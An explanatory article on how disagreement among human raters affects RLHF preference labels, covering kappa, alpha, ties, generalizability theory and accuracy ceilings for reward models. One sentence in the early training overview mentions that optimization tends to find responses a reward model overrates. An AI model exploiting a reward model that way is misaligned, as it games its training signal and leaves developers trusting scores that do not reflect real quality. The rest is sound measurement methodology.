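# What rater disagreement means for preference labels and reward model accuracy

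## Preference labels and how agreement among raters is measured

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then learns to imitate example answers written by people, and finally learns from people's judgments of its own answers. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In it, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Raters often disagree with each other, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. What this disagreement means for training depends on where it comes from. Researchers can investigate this with generalizability theory, a method for dividing the variation in a set of measurements among its sources.

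### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

A preference label is one rater's recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt. Raters, also called annotators or labelers, are often paid contractors, though ordinary users sometimes see two answers side by side and pick one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. A fact settles that comparison, but no fact settles which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Lambert uses the poems in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, to show why developers collect preferences.

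The rating scale affects what raters can express. Lambert describes interfaces that use a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The interface for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Training usually discards the degree of preference and keeps only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all from one person in one sitting. The team then used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number scoring a given response to a given prompt.

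The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. Then b − a is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that the rater chooses A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same probability because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

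If 100 raters judged this pair and 73 of them chose A, the total penalty would be smallest at a score difference of almost exactly 1. Disagreement therefore narrows the gap between the reward model's two scores, but it is impossible to tell from the gap alone why the raters disagreed. The gap is the same whether 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or all 100 lean towards A and would each pick B about one time in four.

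The trained reward model scores the assistant's responses in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant differs more from its version at the start of this stage, because optimization otherwise tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, depends on the same labels but fits the assistant directly to the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Developers now also use labels from AI models, and automatic checks where an answer can be verified, as in mathematics.

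### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same label to the same pair of responses. Five raters form ten pairs of raters. All ten agree in a 5–0 vote, six agree in a 4–1 vote, and four agree in a 3–2 vote. A 3–2 vote has a majority, but its pairwise agreement is 40%, lower than the 50% that raters would average by tossing coins.

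Raters agree on some items by chance, and how often this happens depends on the task. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that chance agreement is higher when there are fewer categories. Two people who label at random agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Uneven category frequencies have a larger effect. If 95% of items belong to one category, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% observed agreement is below chance.

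Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two raters actually reach:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each of the two raters uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With two responses in random order and no ties, each rater should choose the first about half the time, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.60.

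Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example in which two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Their 20 labels comprise 14 zeros and 6 ones. The observers differ on 40% of the items, while two labels drawn at random from those 20 would differ 44.2% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095. In this case, 60% agreement is barely better than chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which suits preference data, where each rater usually sees only a fraction of the pairs. It can also weight disagreements by their size.

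### What ties do to the numbers

Consider two raters who each judge the same 100 pairs of responses and may choose A, B or a tie. The numbers are invented.

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: A** | 32 | 8 | 5 | 45 |
| **Rater 1: tie** | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| **Rater 1: B** | 5 | 6 | 24 | 35 |
| **Total** | 45 | 20 | 35 | 100 |

The labels match on 32 + 6 + 24 = 62 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 62%. Each rater chose A on 45 pairs, a tie on 20 and B on 35. Labels drawn at random in those proportions would match with probability 0.45² + 0.20² + 0.35² = 0.365, so kappa is (0.62 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.40.

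Dropping every pair on which either rater chose a tie leaves 66, and the raters agree on 56 of them, or 85%. Expected agreement rises to 51%, and kappa is 0.69. A third option is to forbid ties from the start. If raters who would have called a tie toss a coin instead, they will agree on about half of the 34 pairs that involve a tie, and raw agreement will be about 73%.

| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
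|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as a third label | 100 | 62% | 0.40 |
| Forbidden, undecided raters guess | 100 | 73% | 0.45 |
| Dropped afterwards | 66 | 85% | 0.69 |

The two raters' opinions don't change across the three rows. Alpha gives a fourth result, 0.57 for the full table, if a tie counts as halfway between A and B and disagreements are weighted by squared distance. It is 0.40 if every mismatch counts the same.

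Real data show much the same pattern. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six language models to 80 two-part questions. On the first part, two raters agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. Excluding ties also raised the agreement expected by chance from 33% to 50%, but this explains only part of the increase, since correcting for chance as kappa does still gives roughly 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without. The rest comes from selection, because excluding ties removed the comparisons in which at least one rater saw no clear winner, reducing the number of rater-to-rater comparisons from 721 to 479.

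Training data often go through a similar filter. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use tie votes when estimating which response is better. They then remove the pairs whose most probable true label is a tie, because their training method needs a preferred response in each pair. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret or compare with a reward model's accuracy unless ties are handled the same way in both.

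### Reliability and validity

Agreement statistics measure reliability (whether a repeated measurement would give the same result), not validity (whether it measures the right thing). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Raters can also share an error. If they all favor the longer response regardless of its content, agreement will be excellent, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to prefer longer responses.

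Low agreement is harder to interpret. Artstein and Poesio infer from inconsistent labels that some annotators are wrong or that the labeling scheme does not fit the data. That inference is sound for tasks such as deciding whether an utterance is a statement or a request for information. With the goldfish poems, the raters may also disagree because their tastes differ, even if both report their taste accurately.

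Pairwise agreement cannot distinguish taste from carelessness. Test-retest agreement, the chance that one rater gives the same label when shown the same pair again later, goes some way towards it. Suppose two raters match each other 70% of the time. If each matches their own earlier labels 95% of the time, most of the disagreement between them is lasting. If each matches their own earlier labels only 72% of the time, most of it is passing noise. (Splitting the variance into components makes this comparison exact.)

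A rater who answers consistently may still be answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three could give the same labels when retested. Their disagreement with each other would then reflect the wording of the instructions, and better instructions might remove it.

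### How many people judge each pair

The number of labels per pair determines which of these quantities a researcher can calculate. Training datasets mostly have many pairs with few labels each. Ouyang and colleagues state that, because of cost, they had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that public preference datasets range from about 10,000 to 300,000 examples. With one label per pair, agreement is unknown unless the developers send a separate sample to several raters.

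A second kind of dataset has a few labels per pair, typically two to five. Shen and colleagues noted a return to smaller, carefully labeled datasets of this kind. A few labels per pair are enough to estimate average agreement over a whole dataset, but not to estimate agreement on any single pair precisely. If 73% of all potential raters prefer A, a majority of a five-person panel will still choose B about one time in eight, and the panel's vote share has a standard error of 20 percentage points.

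The third kind is research datasets with dozens of raters per item. They are small, and many concern harm or safety, where raters often score one response instead of comparing two. Fifty raters reduce the standard error to about 6 percentage points, which is low enough to detect a real split in opinion on individual items. But even with 50 raters, if each answers only once, there is no way to tell how many of the minority would answer differently if asked again.

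Researchers hold three views on how to train on conflicting labels. Huang and colleagues hold that each pair has one underlying preference, which raters report with varying accuracy, so the task is to average out their errors. Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment argue that disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in values, and that a reward model should represent those differences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before anyone averages or models the labels, someone must check whether they express preferences at all.

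## How to split the variance in preference data

Generalizability theory separates the causes of disagreement that pairwise agreement and kappa combine in one number. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues first set out the theory in full in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and researchers have since applied it to essay marking, science tests and blood pressure readings. The older classical test theory divides an observed score into a true score and a single error term. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) presents the newer theory as a way to split that error term by source. The theory uses the arithmetic of analysis of variance to estimate how large each source is, rather than to test whether it exists.

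### Facets, G studies and D studies

In Brennan's running example, an investigator wants to measure how well students write. The students are the objects of measurement. The essay questions and the raters who mark the answers are facets, which are sources of variation in the measurement design. Raters and questions are crossed when every rater marks the answers to every question, and raters are nested within questions when each question has its own set of raters.

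A generalizability (G) study collects data to estimate the variance components. In Brennan's invented data, the variance of a single mark splits as follows.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 |
| Questions (some are harder) | 0.06 |
| Raters (some are stricter) | 0.02 |
| Student × question | 0.15 |
| Student × rater | 0.04 |
| Question × rater | 0.00 |
| Three-way interaction and everything else | 0.12 |

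A D study, or decision study, uses these components to predict how well a planned procedure would work. Averaging over several questions or raters divides each component that involves them by the number averaged over. With three questions and two raters, the student-by-question component falls to 0.15/3 = 0.05, the student-by-rater component to 0.04/2 = 0.02, and the last component to 0.12/6 = 0.02. Their sum, 0.09, is the relative error, which can change the order of the students. The generalizability coefficient is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

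Hard questions and strict raters lower every student's mark equally, so they don't affect the students' ranking, but they matter if there is a pass mark. Including them in the error raises it to 0.12 and gives an absolute coefficient of 0.68.

The total number of ratings is a poor guide to reliability. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, analyzes a California science assessment in which three raters marked each student on five practical tasks. Those 15 marks give an absolute coefficient of 0.70. Ten tasks with one rater would give 0.80 with only 10 marks per student, because students' relative performance changed a great deal from task to task, while the raters barely differed in which students they favored.

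Reliability also depends on how far the investigator wants to generalize. As Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, a facet is random if its conditions represent a larger pool, and fixed if the investigator cares only about the conditions in the study. In the writing example, treating the three questions as fixed makes the student-by-question component signal instead of error, which raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 with the same marks. The result then no longer applies to other questions.

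*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to AI judges, which are language models that evaluate responses in place of people. Three judges assessed whether 141 responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. The D study predicted that three judges with three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge with one wording.

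For preference labels, the natural object of measurement is the pair of responses, and raters and occasions are the facets. A researcher who wants to rank AI systems would instead treat the systems as the objects, which changes what counts as error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from judges who favor particular systems.

### From ratings to choices

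Suppose that raters score single responses on a numerical scale. One score is the sum of seven terms:

score = average + prompt + response + rater + rater × prompt + rater × response + residual

The prompt term measures how much average scores differ between prompts. Responses are nested within prompts because each response answers only one prompt. The rater term measures differences in raters' general leniency. The rater-by-prompt interaction includes cases such as a rater who dislikes requests for legal advice and marks down every response to them. The rater-by-response interaction includes a rater's lasting liking for a particular response. The residual is everything else, mainly occasion noise.

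Now subtract one rater's scores for two responses to the same prompt, shown on the left and right of the screen:

left score − right score = (left response − right response) + (rater × left response − rater × right response) + (left residual − right residual)

The average, prompt, rater and rater-by-prompt terms are the same in both scores, so they cancel in the difference. A lenient rater who scores the responses 5 and 4 and a harsh rater who scores them 2 and 1 both give a difference of 1. Leniency, often a large source of unwanted variance in ratings, therefore has no effect on a pairwise choice. Each remaining variance component doubles because it is now the variance of a difference between two independent terms.

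This cancellation is exact only if the scale has equal steps and enough room at both ends. A harsh rater who gives both responses the lowest score can't express a preference between them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares direct preferences with earlier helpfulness ratings of the same responses on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same rating, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Direct comparisons can capture differences too small for the rating scale.

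Prompts still affect agreement because responses to some prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to others. The two answers about the South African president differ far more than two competent goldfish poems are likely to. A dataset with more factual prompts would therefore show higher agreement, even with the same raters. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a comparable example, in which a reliability statistic of 0.52 depends mostly on the set of responses, although it appears to describe an AI judge. A judge that made no errors would get the same value.

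Pairwise comparison also adds a term that single ratings lack, a rater's bias toward one side of the screen. *DIAL* (2026) cites work from the 1970s that adds this bias to the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses have scores a and b and the bias toward the left is s, then

P(left over right) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

With equally good responses and a bias of 0.2, the rater chooses the left one 55% of the time.

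Part of this bias may be common to all raters. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favored the second response by 5.1%. They may favor what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Assigning positions at random would have ruled out the latter. A shared bias does not lower agreement between raters, so Stanford AIMS Lab recommends showing the pair again with the order swapped, which makes a biased judge contradict itself.

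Leaving position bias out of the model can also distort other estimates. In one *OSCAR* (2026) example, a judge's estimated sensitivity to quality falls from 1 to 0.08 as the bias grows, although the true sensitivity stays at 1.

### A numerical example

Suppose raters give each pair of responses a score that is positive if they prefer the left one, negative if they prefer the right one, and larger in size for stronger preferences. The researcher assigns sides at random, and raters on average favor neither side. The variances below are invented and add up to 1.

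| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.30 | The difference that raters in general see between the responses |
| Side bias | 0.02 | Differences between raters in how much they favor the left |
| Stable rater-by-pair interaction | 0.28 | A rater's lasting departure from the general view of this pair |
| Occasion noise | 0.40 | Variation in one rater's judgment of the same pair |

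Two raters who judge the same pairs share only the pair component, so their scores correlate at 0.30. When one rater judges the same pairs twice in the same layout, the side bias and the stable interaction also repeat, and the correlation is 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.60. If the researcher swaps the sides the second time, the side bias is subtracted instead of added, and the correlation is 0.30 − 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.56. The difference of 0.04 is twice the side-bias component, so showing some repeats in each layout is enough to estimate it.

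These correlations are realistic for matters of taste. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* found that people's ratings of how dominant faces looked correlated at 0.37 with other people's ratings and 0.62 with their own repeat ratings. Brennan warns that the two kinds of correlation are comparable only if they are calculated from similar material, with occasions treated the same way. For instance, if the pairs used to compare two raters differ from the pairs that one rater judges twice, the difference between the correlations may come from the pairs.

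A D study can now predict how well an average score would reflect the view of raters in general:

coefficient = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.28/raters + 0.40/total judgments)

| Plan for each pair | Total judgments | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 1 | 0.31 |
| One rater, five times | 5 | 0.45 |
| Five raters, once each | 5 | 0.69 |
| Five raters, twice each | 10 | 0.76 |
| Ten raters, once each | 10 | 0.82 |
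| One rater, endlessly | no limit | 0.52 |

Having one rater judge a pair repeatedly reduces only the occasion noise. The rater's stable interaction with the pair remains, so the coefficient can't exceed 0.30/(0.30 + 0.28) = 0.52, however many times they repeat it. Adding a second rater reduces both the interaction and the noise, so if every judgment costs the same, new raters are always better than repeats for estimating what raters in general prefer.

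These are relative coefficients. They leave out side bias, because a panel that judges every pair adds the same side bias to each average. But a preference label depends on whether the score is above or below zero, a fixed cutoff, so the absolute coefficient is more relevant to training. For five raters, the absolute coefficient is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70/5) = 0.68. The relative coefficient is also 0.68 if each pair has its own five raters, because side bias then varies from pair to pair.

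A developer who wants an assistant to suit one particular user would count that user's stable interaction as signal. One judgment then has a coefficient of 0.58/0.98 = 0.59, and the average of five judgments has a coefficient of 0.88. The same interaction counts as error if the goal is to find what most people prefer. Generalizability theory can measure the interaction but cannot determine which goal is right.

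If the same five raters judge every pair again a month later, their two sets of averages will correlate at about 0.82. This correlation overstates how well the averages represent raters in general, because some of the consistency comes from the tastes of those five people. The coefficient for raters in general is only 0.69.

### Why raters need to repeat judgments

In the example, the stable interaction is 0.28 and the occasion noise is 0.40. If each rater judges each pair only once, we can estimate only their sum, 0.68, which would be the same if the interaction were 0.08 and the noise were 0.60.

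| | Interaction 0.28, noise 0.40 | Interaction 0.08, noise 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coefficient for five raters, once each | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correlation of one rater with themselves | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coefficient for one rater, endlessly | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The top two rows are identical, and no analysis of single judgments can tell the columns apart. Adding raters does not help, because each new rater also contributes only the sum. Huebner and colleagues note that the highest-order interaction in a crossed design is always mixed with the residual.

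Having raters score some pairs twice separates occasion noise from the stable part of the variance. Subtracting a rater's first score for a pair from the same rater's second score cancels everything stable and leaves only noise. The variance of these differences is twice the noise variance, so it would be 0.80 if the noise variance is 0.40 and 1.20 if it is 0.60. Raters do not have to repeat every pair, because 200 repeated pairs estimate the noise variance with a standard error of about 10% of its value if the noise is roughly normal.

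Repeat ratings can mislead, because raters who remember their first answer will look too consistent and raters who have changed their minds will look noisy. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, attribute variation within one person to passing circumstances such as fatigue and distraction. Their example is a rater who labels the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" true on one trial and false on another.

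Everyone's judgments can also shift between sessions. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people rated artworks and faces in two sessions, and the model includes a term for the session and its interactions with judge and image. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* uses a similar model for images that people rated more than once. Without such terms, a general drift toward lower ratings in the second session would count as random noise.

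### When raters only choose a side

For labels that record only a choice, let P be the probability that a particular rater chooses the left response of a particular pair, and code the label as 1 for left and 0 for right. Even if P never changes, the label varies from one occasion to the next, with variance P(1 − P). Statisticians call this Bernoulli variance. It is 0.25 when P is 0.5, 0.09 when P is 0.9, and zero when the rater always makes the same choice. Stanford AIMS Lab derives a decomposition for right-or-wrong answers that also fits preference labels:

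variance of labels = pair + side bias + rater × pair + average of P(1 − P)

The first three components describe how P varies across pairs and raters. The last is the added Bernoulli variance, which is the form that occasion noise takes in yes-or-no data. Suppose that half of all raters are decisive and half are hesitant, and that they judge two pairs with these probabilities of choosing the left response:

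| | Decisive raters | Hesitant raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Pair 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pair averages are 0.3 above and below the overall average, so the pair component is 0.3² = 0.09. Both groups choose the left option half the time, so the side-bias component is zero. Each probability is 0.1 away from its pair's average, so the interaction component is 0.1² = 0.01. The noise component is the average Bernoulli variance, 0.15. The total is 0.25, of which 36% comes from pairs, 4% from the interaction and 60% from noise.

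Everyone in this example leans the same way on both pairs, but there is still an interaction because some raters are more consistent than others. An interaction in yes-or-no data can therefore come from differences in taste or from differences in care or attention.

The same decomposition applies to the earlier case, in which 73 of 100 raters chose response A. The label variance for that pair is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. All of it is stable if the raters hold firm and opposite preferences, and all of it is Bernoulli variance if each rater has the same 73% chance of choosing A. If everyone voted again, all the raters would repeat their choice in the first case, but only about 61% would in the second.

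If raters choose each side half the time, the total variance is 0.25, and kappa between two randomly chosen raters equals the pair component's share of that variance. Kappa between a rater's first and second labels equals the combined share of the stable components. For the two raters in the earlier example, 70% pairwise agreement gives a kappa of 0.40, so pairs account for 40% of the variance. If test-retest agreement is 95%, its kappa is 0.90, so lasting differences between raters account for 50% and noise for 10%. If test-retest agreement is 72%, its kappa is 0.44, so lasting differences account for 4% and noise for 56%.

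Recording only the choice makes each judgment less informative. In the earlier numerical example, if the scores follow a normal distribution, correlations of 0.30 between raters and 0.60 within a rater correspond to 60% pairwise agreement and 70% test-retest agreement on the choice.

| Share of variance | Scores | Choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 30% | 19% |
| Side bias and stable interaction | 30% | 22% |
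| Noise | 40% | 59% |

A narrow preference now counts as much as a strong one, although the raters' opinions have not changed. With five raters, the coefficient is about 0.55 instead of 0.69, and returning to 0.69 would take about nine. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because rating scales are coarse and raters use them differently.

### What each kind of dataset can identify

With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, a researcher can't separate any of these components. The total variance doesn't help, because it is 0.25 whenever the left response wins half the time, however much the raters agree. If the data identify the raters and the developers assigned sides at random, each rater's share of left choices reveals their side bias, but the other components still can't be separated. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes the same problem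 for evaluations with a single AI judge, where no statistic can isolate a variance component for the judge alone.

A reward model can still learn from pairs with one label each, because it can pool similar pairs. But when it fails to predict a label, you can't tell from that label whether the model is wrong or the rater is unusual. Most of the InstructGPT data have only one label per pair. When a contractor ranks nine responses, only eight of the 36 score differences are independent, and all of them reflect that person's tastes.

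*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) lists PRISM as having about 1,300 raters and 7,500 rated items, with one rater per item because participants rated their own conversations with a chatbot. Conversations are therefore nested within raters. Researchers can compare different people's average ratings, but a low average may mean a strict rater or a rater who started difficult conversations. Researchers also cannot calculate how often two people would agree on the same responses. PRISM does record which language model wrote each response, so researchers can look for people who favor particular models, though this is a much coarser interaction than a liking for particular responses.

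*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-part dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations. In DICES-350, 123 raters each judged all 350 conversations, which is a fully crossed design. In DICES-990, 173 raters each judged some of the 990 conversations, so each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. Researchers can use either part to separate differences between conversations from differences in raters' strictness, but they can't separate stable interactions between rater and conversation from noise, because no rater judged the same conversation twice. The statistical model that Saakyan and colleagues fit to such data has terms for the rater and the item, and a residual that contains both the interactions and the noise.

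DICES is limited as evidence about preference labels in two ways. Raters judged one conversation at a time, so differences in how strict they were add to the variance, whereas these differences would cancel out in a pairwise choice. Aroyo and colleagues also removed 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Any variance components describe only the 104 remaining raters, and a stricter or looser filter would give different values.

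| Design | What a researcher can estimate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, rater unknown | No component | Everything |
| One label per pair, rater known | Side bias | Pair, interaction and noise |
| Each rater judges their own conversations (PRISM) | Differences between raters' average ratings | Leniency with choice of topic; item, interaction and noise |
| Many raters per item, once each (DICES) | Items and raters | Interaction and noise |
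| Many raters per pair, with some repeats | All four components | Nothing in the pairwise model |

A developer can use the last and most expensive design for a small study instead of the whole training set. Brennan recommends a fully crossed G study because researchers can use its variance components to predict the reliability of other designs, including nested ones, but can't use a nested study to predict the reliability of a crossed design. Twenty raters who each judge the same 200 pairs twice would produce 8,000 labels, far fewer than the largest preference datasets contain. The estimates would apply to the main dataset as long as its pairs and raters resemble those in the study.

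## How accurate a model can be when raters disagree

Even a perfect reward model will fail to match some preference labels, because two raters can give the same pair opposite labels and no prediction matches both. The accuracy ceiling is the highest expected accuracy that any model can reach against a stated target. It is never lower than the agreement rate between raters and is usually higher, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Researchers often treat the agreement rate as the ceiling, which usually underestimates how accurate a model can be.

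### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first of two responses. Two randomly chosen raters both choose the first response with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both choose the second with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. A model with no information about who is judging can match a randomly chosen rater at most 80% of the time, by always choosing the first response.

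Over a whole dataset, pairwise agreement a and the ceiling c are averages of these two quantities:

a = average of p² + (1 − p)²

c = average of max(p, 1 − p)

Statisticians call 1 − c, the average of the smaller share, the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces this formula to work from 1968.

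To see how a limits c, let d be the distance between p and one half. The larger share is then ½ + d, and p² + (1 − p)² works out as ½ + 2d². So

a = ½ + 2 × (average of d²)

c = ½ + (average of d)

Since d is at most ½, 2d² is never larger than d, and therefore c is at least a. For the upper limit, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most the square root of (a − ½)/2, which equals √(2a − 1)/2. Together,

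a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If pairwise agreement is 0.73, √0.46 is 0.678 and the ceiling is between 0.73 and 0.84. If agreement is 0.63, √0.26 is 0.510 and the ceiling is between 0.63 and 0.755. (These are agreement rates, not vote shares. A single pair that splits raters 73 to 27 has a pairwise agreement of only 61%.)

The lower limit holds because the best model is at least as accurate as a second rater. If 80% of raters prefer the first response, a second rater is like a model that picks the first response 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular response is more accurate, unless raters are unanimous or evenly split.

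The derivation assumes that there are no ties and that raters are drawn at random from one pool and judge independently. It holds whether they disagree because of taste or noise, since p combines the two.

### Two datasets with the same agreement

Both ends of the range are possible. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, divide items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator chooses at random. They show that with balanced categories, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Agreement of 0.73 gives a kappa of 0.46, so such a dataset has 46 easy pairs and 54 hard ones in every 100. Two raters would agree on all 46 easy pairs and, by chance, on 27 of the hard ones. A model can likewise get all the easy pairs and half of the hard ones right, so its accuracy ceiling is 0.73.

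Suppose instead that every pair splits the raters 84 to 16. Pairwise agreement is again 0.73, but a model that always picks the more popular response is right 84% of the time. The table compares the two datasets and shows the expected votes when five raters judge each pair.

| | Mixed dataset | Even dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 46% unanimous, 54% coin tosses | All split 84 to 16 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.73 | 0.73 |
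| Ceiling against one random label | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 5–0 votes | 49% | 42% |
| 4–1 votes | 17% | 40% |
| 3–2 votes | 34% | 18% |

Real datasets fall between these two extremes. If the pairs' values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, agreement is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.75. At that level of agreement, the ceiling can be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.79.

Researchers who convert agreement into a single accuracy ceiling usually assume the same error rate on every item, which always gives the top of the possible range. *TripScore* (2025), a study of reward scores for AI travel plans, makes this assumption and derives a ceiling of 0.839 from human agreement of 0.717 with three possible labels. It also checks the assumption against how often all three annotators agreed. The observed rate of 0.590 supports the assumption, since equal error rates would give 0.592, whereas a mixture of unanimous items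 and random guesses would give 0.623.

The same check doesn't help with preference labels, because with only two possible labels, the chance that three raters all agree is always (3a − 1)/2. This is 0.595 for both datasets in the table, so telling the datasets apart requires at least four raters per pair.

### Models that beat human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the belief that agreement between annotators sets the upper limit on a system's performance. They found six papers that stated it explicitly, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service could not find one either. The search did find six papers describing 20 systems that had beaten the agreement between their annotators. Median agreement for these systems was 0.75 and median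 performance was 0.836.

These counterexamples are weaker than they look. Most of the papers measured systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's positive labels that are correct with the share of true positives that it finds. They often measured annotators by kappa, which subtracts chance agreement. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two measures are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a text. Chance agreement is not close to zero for a two-way choice such as whether a witness is lying, which is one of their examples. Some systems and annotators were also scored against different targets. In a contest on clinical notes, many systems beat the agreement between two annotators, but only a few beat the agreement between an annotator and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

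*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided both problems with simulations. Two simulated annotators labeled items that differed only in a number x, and each gave a positive label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each annotator labeled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the 1,000 labels agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other, with an average F1 of 0.67 versus 0.58 and a kappa of 0.35 versus 0.16.

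The derivation predicts this. Labels generated this way have a pairwise agreement of about 59% and an accuracy ceiling of about 67.5%. A kappa of 0.35 implies the same accuracy. The model had almost reached the ceiling.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied four things: how much the annotators' thresholds differed, how consistent the annotators were, how much of the information they used was unavailable to the model, and whether the model's answers were noisy. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its lead grew when the annotators differed more, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In the other eight combinations, the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of those its answers were also noisy.

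A reward model's accuracy can be higher or lower than the rate at which raters agree with each other. If it is lower, the model may be missing something that raters respond to. A model can exceed the agreement rate just by always picking the response that most raters prefer, so a higher score doesn't show that it judges better than people.

### How the ceiling depends on the target

So far the target has been one label from a randomly chosen rater. Many test sets use a majority vote instead, which averages out some of the disagreement and can raise the maximum possible accuracy a lot.

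| Target | Mixed dataset | Even dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One random label | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Majority of three raters | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Majority of five raters | 0.73 | 0.97 |
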